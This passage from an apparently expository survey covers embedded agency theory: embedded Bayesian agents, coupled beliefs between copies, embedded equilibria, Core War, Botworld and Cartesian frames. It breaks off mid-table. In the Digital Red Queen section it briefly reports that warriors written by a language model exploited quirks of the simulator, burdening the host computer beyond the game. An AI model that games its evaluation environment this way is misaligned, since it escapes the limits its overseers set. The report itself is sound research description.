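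Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this direct approach would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter found a precise sense in which it can. In their example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes confident that the next reward will match the action, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of matching rewards shrinks towards 0. Ordinary AIXI has this environment on its list, so the probability it assigns to the same run stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are.

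The result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about its action sequence. A sequence that defeats the predictor must be uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by itself.

A small correction called *normalisation* removes the problem in deterministic environments. Some programs in the universal mixture stop, or run forever without printing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. If 1 has probability 0.6 and 0 has probability 0.1, for example, these become 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the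 actions. It follows that uncorrected joint AIXI keeps giving noticeable probability to there being no next symbol in the matching environment, rather than continuing to expect the wrong reward. Whether normalisation also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

### Universes

Meulemans and colleagues use a single list too, and call each item on it a *universe*. A universe $\lambda$ is one probability distribution that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Its conditional probabilities $\lambda(a \mid h)$ describe the agent, and $\lambda(e \mid h, a)$ describe everything else, including any other agents. An *embedded Bayesian agent* gives each universe a weight $w(\lambda)$ and predicts with the weighted average $\rho$. It updates the weights twice in every step, after its action and after the percept that follows:

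$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid h a e) = w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid h, a)}{\rho(e \mid h, a)}.$$

A dualistic agent makes only the second kind of update when it learns about its environment.

Suppose an agent knows that it and its partner run on the same base model, which is equally likely to be A or B. Model A cooperates with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.1. Before it considers its own action, the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.5. If it assumes that it will cooperate, the probability of model A rises to 0.9, and the probability that the partner cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it assumes that it will defect, the probability that the partner cooperates falls to 0.18. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected payoff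 is then 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting.

Within each of these universes, the two players draw their moves independently, and neither move affects the other. The agent's move is evidence about its partner's only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in. If it knew the base model, it would lose this evidence and defect.

To choose a policy, the agent takes the percept half of $\rho$ and combines it with each candidate policy $\pi$ in turn:

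$$\rho^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \rho(e_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k).$$

The policy with the highest expected discounted reward is the *embedded best response*. For the formula to work, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ must be defined even for actions the agent is almost sure not to take. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that $\rho$ gives every finite history a positive probability. A single universe in which everything happens at random is enough for this.

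The formula drops $\rho(a \mid h)$, the agent's prediction of its own next action. This partly answers Spohn and Levi, who objected to agents that assign probabilities to their own choices. An embedded best responder doesn't use this prediction as a reason for or against any action. But it still needs to know how probable each action is in each *universe*, because those probabilities determine what the action is evidence for.

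If every universe the agent considers possible is deterministic, each action it takes rules out every universe in which it does something else. Meulemans and colleagues say that the agent then acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, although the real universe may have determined that choice long ago.

### Similarity as shared information

In the example with two base models, learning the agent's policy would reveal its partner's. Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of connection with information theory. They write each universe as a pair of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, and define its degree of *functional similarity* as

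$$S(\lambda, w) = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}.$$

The average of this quantity over all universes is the *mutual information* between policy and environment, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, each universe, policy and environment has weight 1/2, so the similarity is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. If all four combinations of base models for the agent and its partner were equally likely, the similarity would be 0.

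When the similarity is zero everywhere, $w(\pi, \nu) = w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ and the agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one. Its action shifts weight between policies but leaves the relative weights of the environments unchanged, so it gives the agent no evidence about anyone else. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for embedded best responders and for agents that plan a fixed number of steps, which then reduce to Self-AIXI and its relatives.

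The name "functional similarity" is a little misleading. If the agent knew that its partner ran on the *other* base model, the mutual information would still be 1 bit, but cooperating would be evidence that the partner defects. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity measures any coupling of beliefs, but they keep the name because they are interested in coupling that comes from resemblance.

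Taking similarity into account can also improve predictions. A Bayesian predictor's total error has an upper limit that depends on the weight it first gave to the truth. This limit is 1 bit for an agent that considers only the two matching universes, and 2 bits for one that keeps separate beliefs about itself and its partner. The limits may be loose, so a lower limit does not guarantee lower error in any particular universe. However, the first agent predicts at least as well as the second when errors are averaged over all universes according to its prior.

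Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple explanations is enough to make an agent start with coupled beliefs. If a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. A universe with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000, because the program can use the same code twice. They prove that Solomonoff's prior always couples policies with environments, whatever programming language defines it, and that there are pairs with arbitrarily high similarity.

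### Copies that have to find out

Meulemans and colleagues consider two embedded agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The agents have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they are copies, but they don't know it. They care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation or fear punishment. Each agent's prior gives probability $\alpha$ to the other player being an exact copy that runs the same deterministic policy, and probability $1-\alpha$ to the two policies being independent draws from the same distribution.

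Since the agents are copies, they always make the same move. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a random policy defects $k$ times in a row against an opponent who also defects. A pair of copies produces $k$ rounds of mutual defection with probability $m_k$, and a pair of strangers with probability $m_k^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy after $k$ such rounds is

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k + (1-\alpha)m_k^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

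The agent's next move doesn't change this figure, because a move is equally likely from the agent whether its partner is a copy or a stranger. The comparison is then the same as for a single round against a possible copy, in which cooperating is worth $2p_k - 1$ more than defecting. The agent cooperates when $p_k$ exceeds 1/2, which happens when

$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1 + m_k}.$$

This is the threshold that Meulemans and colleagues give. Take $\alpha = 0.2$ and a toy prior with $m_k = 0.1 + 0.9/2^k$, so that one random policy in ten defects forever and the others gradually drop out:

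| Mutual defections so far | $m_k$ | Threshold for $\alpha$ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.355 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.245 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.175 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

The agents defect for three rounds and cooperate in the fourth. The switch is strong evidence that the other agent is a copy, because only 5.6 per cent of random policies defect exactly three times and then cooperate. After the fourth round, each agent is 82 per cent sure of this. Every further match can only raise this probability, so they cooperate from then on.

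A permanent defector could exploit such an agent only once, in the fourth round, when the agent would cooperate and get 0 instead of 1. Copies can't make different moves after identical histories, so the agent would then know that its opponent was not a copy and would defect in every later round.

The outcome depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ above 0.5, the agents cooperate immediately. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they defect for seven rounds and then cooperate. With $\alpha = 0.09$, they defect forever, because the threshold never falls below 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. One policy in ten would have defected all along, so matching defections never become convincing evidence that an agent is playing against a copy of itself, however long they play.

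### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in this game is not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues use a new concept, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, to describe where their agents end up. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to that agent's beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. In the $\varepsilon$ version, the beliefs only have to be within $\varepsilon$ of those probabilities.

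The usual formula for conditional probability is undefined when an action has probability 0, as defection does when both players always cooperate and know this. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit instead. Suppose a player believes that both cooperate with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. However small $\varepsilon$ gets, the partner always defects when the player defects. In the limit, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so cooperation is a best response, and nothing that happens contradicts the belief behind it.

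A different sequence of beliefs could also support mutual defection, and two players might hold incompatible beliefs about actions they would otherwise never take. An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom by requiring all players to accept the same set of possible universes and the same probability distribution $q$ over them. For example, $q$ might reflect that the players are siblings or that one developer has trained them against copies of themselves. A player considering an action it would otherwise never take uses $q$ to predict what would accompany that action.

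Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, with a $q$ that keeps the other players' policies fixed. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces. For dualistic players in repeated games, by contrast, Kalai and Lehrer proved that every subjective equilibrium leads to the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

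The definitions draw on the *dependency equilibria* that Spohn proposed in the 2000s. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. Each player evaluates an action by the others' behaviour conditional on it, and every action that the player sometimes takes must be at least as good as every alternative. Spohn uses the same kind of limit for actions with probability 0. His concept describes a single round and uses the same distribution for all players, whereas in a subjective embedded equilibrium each agent has its own beliefs, which it may have learned over time. Spohn also justified his concept differently, with a theory in which the players' decision processes can be causally linked.

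| | If a player considers a different action, it expects the others to | Can it support cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | keep their strategies | No |
| Correlated | act on the same signals as before | No |
| Dependency | act as one joint distribution implies, given that action | Yes |
| Subjective embedded | act as the player's own beliefs imply, given that action | Yes |
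| Embedded | act as the agreed distribution $q$ implies, given that action | Yes |

Correlated equilibrium relies on a different comparison between actions, so it is not just a weaker version of these ideas. In Aumann's game of chicken, a fair coin could decide which driver swerves. Each driver does best to obey if the other does, so the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Under it, the driver who goes straight gets 7 and the one who swerves gets 2. A driver who compared the actions by these payoffs would never want to swerve, so the arrangement is not a dependency equilibrium. Aumann's driver instead compares obeying a signal that has already arrived with disobeying it.

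### What the agents are guaranteed to learn

Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence for infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see everyone's moves. Each agent must play an embedded best response, and its mixture must have a grain of uncertainty. The mixture must also have a grain of truth, which means it gives positive weight to the actual universe containing the agent and its opponents. Then for any $\varepsilon$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the agents play an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. If they also share the same mixture, their play is within $\varepsilon$ of the play in some $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium. The copies above meet all these conditions, because the prior includes the policy "defect three times, then cooperate forever".

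The guarantee is much weaker if the agents have private observations and don't know the rewards in advance. They converge to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's private history serves as a signal. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such games *any* set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. Dogmatic beliefs, such as the untested fear of hell in matching pennies, are enough.

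Dualistic agents can fall into the same trap, but coupled beliefs create another way to fall into it. An embedded agent can treat its own unusual action as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, even if the action itself is harmless. Demski and Garrabrant's robot makes this mistake when it thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Thompson sampling might help, but nobody has yet adapted it to these agents, and an agent that explores at random may also damage itself.

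In games with unknown rules, dualistic agents can learn to cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives probability $\alpha$ to an environment that copies its moves, and otherwise expects an independent opponent. After $k$ mutual defections, the probability of the copying environment is $\alpha / (\alpha + (1-\alpha)m_k)$, the same formula as before. With the toy numbers, two such agents would also defect three times and then cooperate, but each would do so because it falsely believed that its own move *causes* the other's.

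So a dualistic agent with the right prior can match any behaviour that the embedded theory allows in these games. Meulemans and colleagues reply that simplicity favours a universe with two copies of one agent, whereas a large weight for a copying environment is harder to justify. This is doubtful for agents that know nothing about the rules. Wyeth and Hutter use almost the same environment, in which each percept repeats the action, and call it the simplest possible one, so a prior that favours short programs will give it considerable weight. The reply is stronger for agents that know they are playing against someone who moves at the same time, because this rules out an environment that waits for their move and copies it, but not an opponent who is a copy of them.

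### A predictor that predicts its own users

The convergence theorems require a grain of truth, but an agent that considers only computable universes is, like AIXI, uncomputable, so none of those universes can contain it. Reflective oracles solve this problem for embedded agents much as they do for dualistic ones. Meulemans and colleagues also propose the *reflective universal inductor* as an alternative.

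The inductor is a mixture $\rho$ of all programs that can query an oracle, weighted by simplicity. The oracle answers questions of the form "Given the sequence so far, does $\rho$ give the next bit a probability greater than $p$?" The programs can therefore query the predictions of the mixture they belong to. One of them might describe a universe with two agents, each of which uses $\rho$ to predict the other. As with reflective oracles, a consistent set of answers is possible because the oracle can answer randomly when the probability is exactly $p$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists for every suitable prior, though it may not be unique.

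The inductor handles programs that never finish more naturally than a reflective oracle does. A reflective oracle has to divide the probability that a program never finishes among the possible outputs, whereas the inductor doesn't assign it to any output. For an agent, this unassigned probability can represent the possibility that the universe, including the agent, ends.

In exchange, programs must limit how many times they query the oracle for each bit they print, and must set that limit before the first query. An exact embedded best response can require infinitely many queries, so agents that use the inductor have to approximate one. They still converge to an approximate equilibrium if they plan further and further ahead and their errors shrink to zero. They must also share a prior, because it is built into the oracle. With a reflective oracle, agents can have different priors and plan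 without a horizon.

### Evidence, priors and a shared starting point

A causal decision theorist will object to the fourth round of the copies' game. Each agent thinks there is a 46 per cent chance that it faces a stranger, and defecting would earn it 1 more against its partner's upcoming move, whoever the partner is. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory suits an agent that intervenes from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in the universe, so treating its choice as an outside intervention would throw away evidence. They also note that, in practice, today's sequence-predicting models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily show what an intervention would do.

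This defends the agent's predictions better than its choices. To find a best response, the agent removes its own predicted behaviour from $\rho$ and inserts every possible policy in turn, as an outside planner would. So it treats its deliberation as part of the universe only when predicting. Meulemans and colleagues see an advantage over *functional decision theory*, which asks what would happen if the agent's decision procedure, wherever it runs, had a different output. For a deterministic program, this means supposing that a mathematical fact is false, and nobody has satisfactorily defined how to do that. An embedded agent gets a similar result from ordinary uncertainty about which program it is. It needs that uncertainty, because an agent that had fully worked out its own program would again have to reason about an action with probability 0.

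Wyeth and Hutter also criticize this form of evidential reasoning, which joint AIXI shares, as somewhat short-sighted. The agent plans ahead, but it conditions each prediction only on actions up to that point, not on the later actions it already intends to take.

The prior is a more serious difficulty, since changing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.09 in the toy example turns permanent cooperation into permanent defection. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ because a universe with two copies of an agent needs roughly half as long a description as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But the agent has to compare a copy with *all* the different agents it could face, not just one. Each has a tiny weight, but together they may weigh as much as the copy or more. The balance then depends on details such as how many bits it takes to encode "use the same program again", which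 vary with the programming language that defines the prior. The proof that Solomonoff's prior is always coupled doesn't show that the coupling is strong enough to change what an agent does.

The agents also agree on a great deal before they meet. Whether they use reflective oracles or the inductor, they all consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent with one another. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and leave it to future work to find agents that can reach mutual predictions without it. The agents also can't be built as defined, because they are uncomputable. A practical version would probably lose the grain of truth, and would have to replace exact Bayesian updating with a method that needs less computation, such as training a neural network on past interactions. It is unknown how much of the theory would still hold after these changes.

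### A world made of actions and observations

Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification among their unsolved problems. Their universes can at least describe an agent whose behaviour changes for the worse, because $\lambda(a \mid h)$ may depend on anything in the history. Whether the agent takes such a change into account depends on how it plans.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 1 immediately, but a strong magnet there will overwrite its control program and leave it idle forever. The safe route earns 0 now and 1 in every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is worth 9 and the shortcut 1. Suppose also that the robot correctly believes that the shortcut would leave it idle, and that a damaged robot would still earn 1 per step if it somehow issued the command to work.

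An embedded best responder ignores its predictions about its own future actions. It evaluates the shortcut under the policy "after the shortcut, keep working", gets a value of 1 + 9 = 10, and takes it. A one-step planner of the kind that Self-AIXI introduced uses its self-model to predict what it will do after the current action. It expects to stand idle after the shortcut, so it values the shortcut at 1 and takes the safe route. Only the best responder assumes that its policy is protected. However, the one-step planner may never learn to respond optimally to its own beliefs, and lengthening its horizon to fix this gradually reintroduces the assumption that its policy is protected.

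A modeller could avoid the mistake by treating the damage as a change in the environment, like the override for the reprogrammed warehouse robot, but the agent itself would still be intact in the model. The convergence theorems apply only to an intact agent anyway, since they assume that its policy produces the real actions at every step.

The universes also leave out most of what makes an agent physical. Each is a distribution over sequences of actions and percepts drawn from fixed lists, and the theorems concern a fixed number of agents. As with players that have a reflective oracle, thinking uses no time or resources. Meulemans and colleagues count two programs as the same universe if they give every sequence the same probability, so it makes no difference where in the universe the agent's policy is stored, or how much work it took to choose an action, unless a later percept or action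 depends on it.

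## Programs that share one memory and can overwrite each other

In the universes of Meulemans and colleagues, the location of an agent's policy and the number of steps it takes to run have no effect. In Core War, a programming game that D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created in 1984, either can determine whether a program wins. Two programs, called *warriors*, share the same computer memory. People write each warrior to make the other crash, but they can't intervene once a match has started.

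### The rules of Core War

The memory, or *core*, is a ring of 8,000 cells, so cell 0 comes after cell 7,999. Each cell holds one instruction in a simple language called Redcode. A simulator puts the warriors in random places, at least 1,000 cells apart under the original rules. It gives each warrior a *process*, a pointer to the next instruction the warrior will run. The warriors then take turns running one instruction each. After each instruction, the process moves to the next cell, unless the instruction makes it jump elsewhere.

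Some cells hold plain data, which no process can run. A process that reaches such a cell dies, and a warrior loses when its last process dies. If both warriors are still running when time is up, the match is a draw.

The core doesn't separate code from data or reserve cells for particular warriors, so any warrior can overwrite any cell. Addresses are relative, counted forwards or backwards from the instruction that uses them, so a warrior can't find out where in the ring it is.

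The simplest warrior, Imp, is a single instruction, `MOV 0 1`. This copies the cell zero places ahead, which is the instruction itself, into the next cell. The process then moves to that cell and runs the copy. Imp travels round the ring at one cell per turn and leaves copies behind it.

Dwarf has four cells and stays where it is:

```
cell 1   DAT -1        a number: the distance from here to the target
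cell 2   ADD #5 -1     add 5 to the number in the previous cell
cell 3   MOV #0 @-2    write a 0 into the target cell
cell 4   JMP -2        go back to cell 2
```

Dwarf starts at cell 2. The number in cell 1 goes from −1 to 4, so the target is four cells past cell 1, at cell 5. The next targets are cells 10, 15 and so on. A 0 counts as data, so it works as a bomb that kills any process that reaches it. Since 8,000 is a multiple of 5, the bombs wrap around from cell 7,995 to cells 0 and 5, and never hit Dwarf itself. They will hit any other stationary warrior with more than four instructions.

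### Imp meets Dwarf

Suppose Dwarf is in cells 1 to 4 and moves first. Its bombs advance five cells every three turns, while Imp advances three, so the bombs gain two cells on Imp each time. To kill Imp, a bomb has to land on the cell that Imp will run next. If Imp starts at cell 2,000, the 999th bomb hits that cell, 4,995, and Dwarf wins. If Imp starts one cell later, at 2,001, the 999th bomb lands one cell behind it and the 1,000th lands one cell ahead, where Imp copies itself over the bomb.

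If Imp starts at cell 7,000, it reaches Dwarf before the bombs can catch up:

| Turn | Dwarf's process | Imp's process |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | in cell 3, bombs cell 1,670 | in cell 0, copies itself to cell 1 |
| 1,002 | in cell 4, jumps back to cell 2 | in cell 1, copies itself to cell 2 |
| 1,003 | in cell 2, runs Imp's instruction | in cell 2, copies itself to cell 3 |
| 1,004 | in cell 3, runs Imp's instruction | in cell 3, copies itself to cell 4 |

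At turn 1,003, Dwarf's process reaches the cell that used to contain its `ADD` instruction and runs a copy of Imp instead. From then on, both processes run Imp, and the match is a draw. Dwarf's process still gets its turns, but it now follows the other warrior's program. The modeller had to add an override variable to imitate the reprogrammed warehouse robot in a stochastic game, whereas here the same event is an ordinary copy from one cell to another.

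If Imp starts one cell further back, at 6,999, it writes itself into cell 1 just before Dwarf adds 5 to the number there. That number is now part of Imp's instruction, so the addition changes "copy to the next cell" to "copy six cells ahead". Imp's process runs the altered instruction and moves on to cell 2, which still contains Dwarf's code. Both processes are then running Dwarf's program, and their bombs land on cells 7, 12, 17 and so on. About 2,400 turns later, Imp's process bombs cell 2, and Dwarf loses because its process is the next to reach that cell.

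Across all permitted starting positions, Dwarf wins about 18 per cent of the matches, Imp wins about 27 per cent, and the rest are draws.

### Which assumptions survive

Core War does not protect an agent's policy, because each warrior's code sits in shared memory where opponents can overwrite it. A warrior can try to compensate by repairing its own code. An early warrior called Scanner kept two copies of itself, ran one, and used it to check and correct the other. This works only if the running copy is undamaged, because otherwise Scanner overwrites the good copy to match the bad one. Another type of warrior, the *vampire*, scatters jump instructions that send an opponent's processes into the vampire's code. A warrior can change what another's process finds in a cell, but it can't directly change the pointer that marks the process's place in memory, or alter the simulator.

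When a warrior computes what to do next, each comparison takes a turn, and each extra instruction occupies a cell that a bomb might hit. A warrior that checked 100 cells one by one would give Dwarf time to drop at least 33 bombs. Some warriors attack their opponents' computation directly by dropping an instruction that starts new processes. An opponent that runs it fills up with processes that only start more processes. All of a warrior's processes share its turns, so the useful ones almost stop, and the attacker then has time to kill them.

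The channels are only partly fixed. The instruction set is given in advance, but it has no instructions for sending or receiving messages. A warrior can detect another only through changes in the memory, and it may have to build its own sensors. A warrior called Raidar left a buffer of empty cells on each side of itself, filled the 100 cells beyond each buffer with 1s, and kept checking the 1s. If they had changed, it moved to the far side of the damage. These sensors were ordinary memory cells, so anything that could damage Raidar could damage them too.

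The number of players is fixed only in the simulator's records. Later versions of the game let a warrior start thousands of processes, and *replicators* fill the core with copies of themselves. The simulator keeps a list of processes for each warrior and uses these lists to determine the winner. After turn 1,003 in the match above, it still counts two players, although the only program left running is Imp.

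The two programmers choose their warriors' code independently. But once a match has begun, we can't vary one warrior's behaviour while holding the other's fixed, because each may rewrite the other. We can hold only the opponent's starting code fixed. Identical code can also produce different results, depending on where the warriors start. When two Dwarfs meet, each wins 30 per cent of matches, and the remaining 40 per cent have no winner.

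### Evolving warriors with a language model

A warrior's performance is hard to predict on paper, because a small change in its code or position can reverse the result. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for good warriors instead. The title refers to the hypothesis in evolutionary biology that organisms must keep adapting just to hold their place among competitors that are also adapting.

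Their method works in rounds. It starts with one warrior, $w_0$, and in round $t$ it looks for a new warrior that does as well as possible against all the earlier winners together:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\, \{w_0, \ldots, w_{t-1}\})\big].$$

The earlier winners no longer change, so each round is a search for a best response to fixed opponents.

In a battle with $N$ warriors and $T$ steps, the warriors still alive at each step share $N/T$ points equally. Suppose one of two warriors dies a quarter of the way through. The survivor gets half of the points for the first quarter and all of them afterwards, for a total of 1.75, and the loser gets 0.25. If both survive to the end, each gets 1. A warrior therefore gains both by surviving and by killing its opponents early.

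The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and altered existing ones. Larger models did not do significantly better in early tests. Within each round, the search sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much of the memory they used, and kept the best warrior of each kind. The results were clearly worse when Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall. Battles ran for up to 80,000 steps in a core of 8,000 cells, and each score was an average over 20 random placements.

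The first experiment was a single round of 1,000 steps of search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without search, a warrior written by the model beat 1.7 per cent of the human ones on average, and the best of eight attempts for each opponent beat 22.1 per cent. The search produced a specialist for each opponent, and together these specialists beat 89.1 per cent of the human warriors and beat or tied 96.3 per cent. But each had adapted closely to its own opponent, and a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the human warriors on average.

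Over repeated rounds, the evolved warriors became better at fighting unfamiliar opponents, even when each new warrior trained only against the latest winner. The experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. It measured an evolved warrior's *generality* as the share of 317 human-written warriors it could beat or tie. One of the best evolved warriors beat 80.1 per cent of them and beat or tied 84.5 per cent.

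Evolved warriors sometimes form rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training new warriors against up to ten previous winners, instead of only the last one, also reduced the number of these cycles by 77 per cent.

Warriors from different runs also had increasingly similar scores against the same human-written opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. If the fitted curve is right, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

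The highest-scoring warriors tended to start many processes, since an opponent then has to stop them all. Running in many places at once appears to help in a world that doesn't protect policies. Kumar and colleagues treat this finding as a rough guide, because it averages scores earned against different opponents.

They also tested how well a warrior's code predicts its generality. A simple statistical model given a numerical summary of each warrior's code explained 46 per cent of the variation in generality without simulating any battles. Proof-based programs such as FairBot rely on proofs about one particular opponent. This method gives only a rough forecast of average performance, but it works on code too chaotic to analyse exactly.

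Programs in this closed world could still affect the real computer running the simulator, which is not supposed to be part of the game. Some of the model's warriors exploited quirks of the simulator, for example by producing extremely large numbers that burden the computer, and the experimenters had to add code to deal with these exploits.

### Botworld

Warriors have little opportunity to reason about each other, because spending a few dozen turns on analysis can be fatal. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein designed a slower world to allow such reasoning. MIRI's *New Report* (2014) describes it as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents.

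Botworld is a grid of squares and walls. A square can hold any number of robots and items, and each robot contains a small computer. At every step, the rules read a command from each robot's output register, resolve conflicts between the commands, and update the robots and items. Each robot then receives a list of what is in its square and what the robots there have just done. Finally, its computer runs for a limited number of ticks to prepare the next command.

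A robot can run a command that reveals the complete state of another robot's computer. It can also take apart another robot that isn't protected by a shield and use the parts to build a robot with a different program. A capable robot could turn its enemies into allies this way. The players are humans, not robots. Each player usually programs one robot at the start, and at the end scores the items that robots have brought to the player's home square, including robots that used to work for other players.

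Soares and Fallenstein wanted concrete problems in which the usual separation between agent and environment leads to mistakes. One such mistake is to assume that a robot's success depends only on the actions it takes. Suppose another robot in the next square carries a valuable item. It inspects visitors and takes the item to a visitor's home square only if the visitor's computer contains the shortest possible program that does nothing. A clever visitor might work this out, enter the square and stay still. It would then act exactly as the do-nothing program does, but it would get no item because its code is different. To succeed, it would have to replace its program with the do-nothing one.

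This problem is a playable version of Orseau and Ring's environment that reads an agent's code and singles out one program. AIXI cannot represent the problem properly because it compares policies only by the actions they produce.

*Exploring Botworld* (2014) describes Botworld as a tool for reasoning about theories of AI, not an arena for programming contests. Botworld's games pose problems without giving a general account of how a robot should solve them. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that Botworld still has a boundary between agent and environment, though one that robots can break. A robot's computer is a basic object in the rules, with its own registers and a fixed allowance of ticks. Other robots can read or destroy it, but it doesn't overheat, and one robot's calculations don't slow down another's. Botworld thus keeps more of the standard assumptions than Core War, where the same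 few thousand cells hold the programs' code, their data and the instructions they use to attack each other.

### Bits on the world's tape

Core War and Botworld are particular worlds, whereas Orseau and Ring wanted a measure of intelligence for agents inside any computable world. They combined Russell's bounded optimality with Shane Legg's *universal intelligence* and extended both to their space-time-embedded agent. Universal intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

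This agent starts as a string of bits $b$ on the world's tape. In outline, its score is the average value of everything that happens afterwards:

$$\text{score}(b) = \sum_{\rho} w(\rho)\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\,U \mid b \text{ is on the tape at the start}\,\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is a possible world, $w(\rho)$ is its weight, and $U$ measures how good the resulting history is. The best agent is the highest-scoring string that fits in the available space. The formula contains no actions, observations or policies. If something overwrites the string's bits on the second step, the history continues and the score reflects the result.

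*Digital Red Queen* measures a warrior's generality with a small, practical version of this. The string $b$ is the warrior's starting code, each possible world contains one of 317 opponents, and $U$ is 1 if the warrior wins or ties and 0 otherwise.

The comparison also helps explain why Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory. Generality can be used to rank warriors, but not to explain why one is better than another or how to write a good one. A theory like AIXI specifies how an agent should turn evidence into an action, but for bits on a tape there is no general way to decide what counts as either. Wyeth and Hutter prefer the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, calling it excellent and perhaps underappreciated. But it assumes unlimited computation, so they find it unclear how it applies to an agent that repeatedly improves itself.

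Their doubt is reasonable for a theory meant to cover every world, but stronger assumptions about one world can make the approach informative again. In Redcode, with 8,000 cells, relative addresses and one instruction per turn, we can prove that a bomber with a spacing of five never hits itself, and explain why it helps to have many processes. We can't expect these results to hold in other worlds.

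### The designer outside the memory

All these models still have someone or something outside the world. In Core War, a programmer writes the warrior. In Botworld, a player sets up the first robot, and in Orseau and Ring's model, something has to choose $b$. In *Digital Red Queen*, all the adaptation from one battle to the next came from the language model and the selection procedure, and no warrior could overwrite either.

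As a result, standard game theory applies again one level up. Suppose that two designers can each submit Imp or Dwarf, and score 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Two Imps never catch each other, so their match is always a draw. The percentages above give the average scores for the mixed matches:

| | Designer 2 submits Imp | Designer 2 submits Dwarf |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1 submits Imp** | 0, 0 | 0.09, −0.09 |
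| **Designer 1 submits Dwarf** | −0.09, 0.09 | 0, 0 |

Imp is the better choice against either opponent, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both designers to submit it. The designers choose independently from fixed options, with no time limit, and nothing in the core can affect them. This game resembles one between programs with read-only code, except that a warrior can change the other designer's program after submission.

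Putting the designers into a larger memory would still leave the need for an outsider, because nothing would be left to vary. The same was true of the robots whose whole programs went into the state of a stochastic game.

### Cutting one world into agents

Instead of looking for a final boundary, one can study how different boundaries in the same world relate to each other. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, developed a mathematical tool for this called a *Cartesian frame*. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it as a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair:

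$$A \times E \to W.$$

We can write a frame as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and a world in each cell. This looks like a normal-form game with worlds in place of payoffs. The environment's options can include other agents' choices, and an option can be a single act or a plan for a whole lifetime. The set of worlds $W$ can be as detailed or as coarse as we like.

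Suppose $N$ players can each press one shared button, and $W$ contains only two worlds, "pressed" and "not pressed". If we treat the players as one team, the team has $2^N$ combinations of presses to choose from, and the environment has only one option. All but one of the combinations lead to "pressed", so once we remove duplicate rows, the team has two options and can bring about either world.

We can also describe the same situation from the point of view of one player, and treat the others as part of the environment:

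| | Someone else presses | Nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
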